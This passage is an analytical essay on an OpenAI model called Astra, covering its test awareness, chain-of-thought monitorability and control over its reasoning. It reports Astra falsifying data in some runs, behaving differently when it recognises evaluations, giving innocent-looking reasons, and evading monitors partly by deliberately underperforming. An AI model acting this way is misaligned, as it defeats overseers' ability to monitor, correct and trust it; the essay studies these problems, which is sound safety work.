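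Astra may also have behaved well in some tests because it recognized that they were tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

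### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can monitor it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI reports that this monitoring is substantially less effective with Astra than with Sol. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and some are almost empty. Most of the difference disappears when the two models' chains are equally long, but in a few tests Astra still gives an innocent-looking reason for an answer that something else influenced.

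Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave several models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning. With chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to describe sunlight on a desk, it could do so and still answer an unrelated question correctly. When told to evade monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, including by deliberately doing badly in evaluations. OpenAI found no sign that it can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

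These findings make the lower misbehavior rates harder to interpret. OpenAI judged the 54,218 coding tasks partly by reading the chains of thought. If its monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehavior was less than half its rate for Sol's, flags could fall from 73 to 34 even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. The planted-shortcut test is less vulnerable to this problem because an attack is visible in the model's actions.

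### Did optimization pressure cause it?

Readable reasoning is a useful test of the slack argument because OpenAI has tried to keep it out of the reward. Pachocki says the company rewards the results of reasoning but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything. Earlier models still reasoned readably, presumably because writing out the steps helped them get the right answer.

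The strongest evidence that optimization contributed is that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, more than in previous models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause but says it is fairly confident that training did not significantly grade the chains of thought directly.

OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of some earlier models during training and concluded that this probably did little harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying those models.

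Pressure could also have been indirect. Pachocki notes that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. *Monitoring Monitorability* warns that length penalties could teach models to compress their reasoning. If Astra was trained with such a penalty, its short chains would be a clear case of a model giving up a value its training objective omitted in order to get more reward.

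Another explanation is that Astra needs written reasoning less. OpenAI found that it can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and Pachocki attributes this kind of gain to better pretraining. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that an OpenAI researcher also attributed the change to greater intelligence rather than the model's architecture.

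Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, which raises the question of whether the architecture caused the increase in control. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture was not the cause, but outsiders can't check this.

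*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Allowing longer contexts in training may reduce this benefit, even as performance improves.

Optimization pressure therefore probably played some part in Astra's case, but nobody has separated its effect from that of a stronger starting model. To do so, researchers could give the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare how well monitors can read the resulting models' reasoning. Even if more training made the reasoning harder to read, the result might not fit the slack argument exactly. Astra may have stopped writing down its reasoning because it no longer needed to, without gaining any reward from the change. Values can drift in the same way, so slack doesn't guarantee that they survive.

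### Restraints that developers can keep

The theorem's bleak conclusion depends on a fixed proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider ways for people to intervene. One remedy is to stop the system from changing attributes that the proxy omits. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being are held at 5, the proxy's optimum sets the other two attributes to 5 each, which gives the highest possible utility of 20. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy, since it discourages all changes from the starting model, including those the developers didn't think of. Developers can also keep other restraints that they chose, but some of what limits training today is the weakness of current methods, which better methods will remove.

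Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever the person currently cares about most, relative to the resources it takes. At the start of the example, the proxy should reward revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, a small increase in any of them is worth the same, and the person should change the proxy or stop. If the system is efficient, this guarantees improvement up to that point, as long as the system moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. In their model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

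OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode in a similar way. It withdrew the update and promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change training to steer the model away from flattery. People could see that flattery quickly, but a harm that shows up mainly in a model's reasoning is harder to correct if the reasoning no longer reveals it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

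OpenAI says it will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. Pachocki writes that the company will withhold further scaling if necessary. In a reply to Pachocki that Fortune quoted, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that others might adopt less readable designs even if OpenAI goes no further. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.
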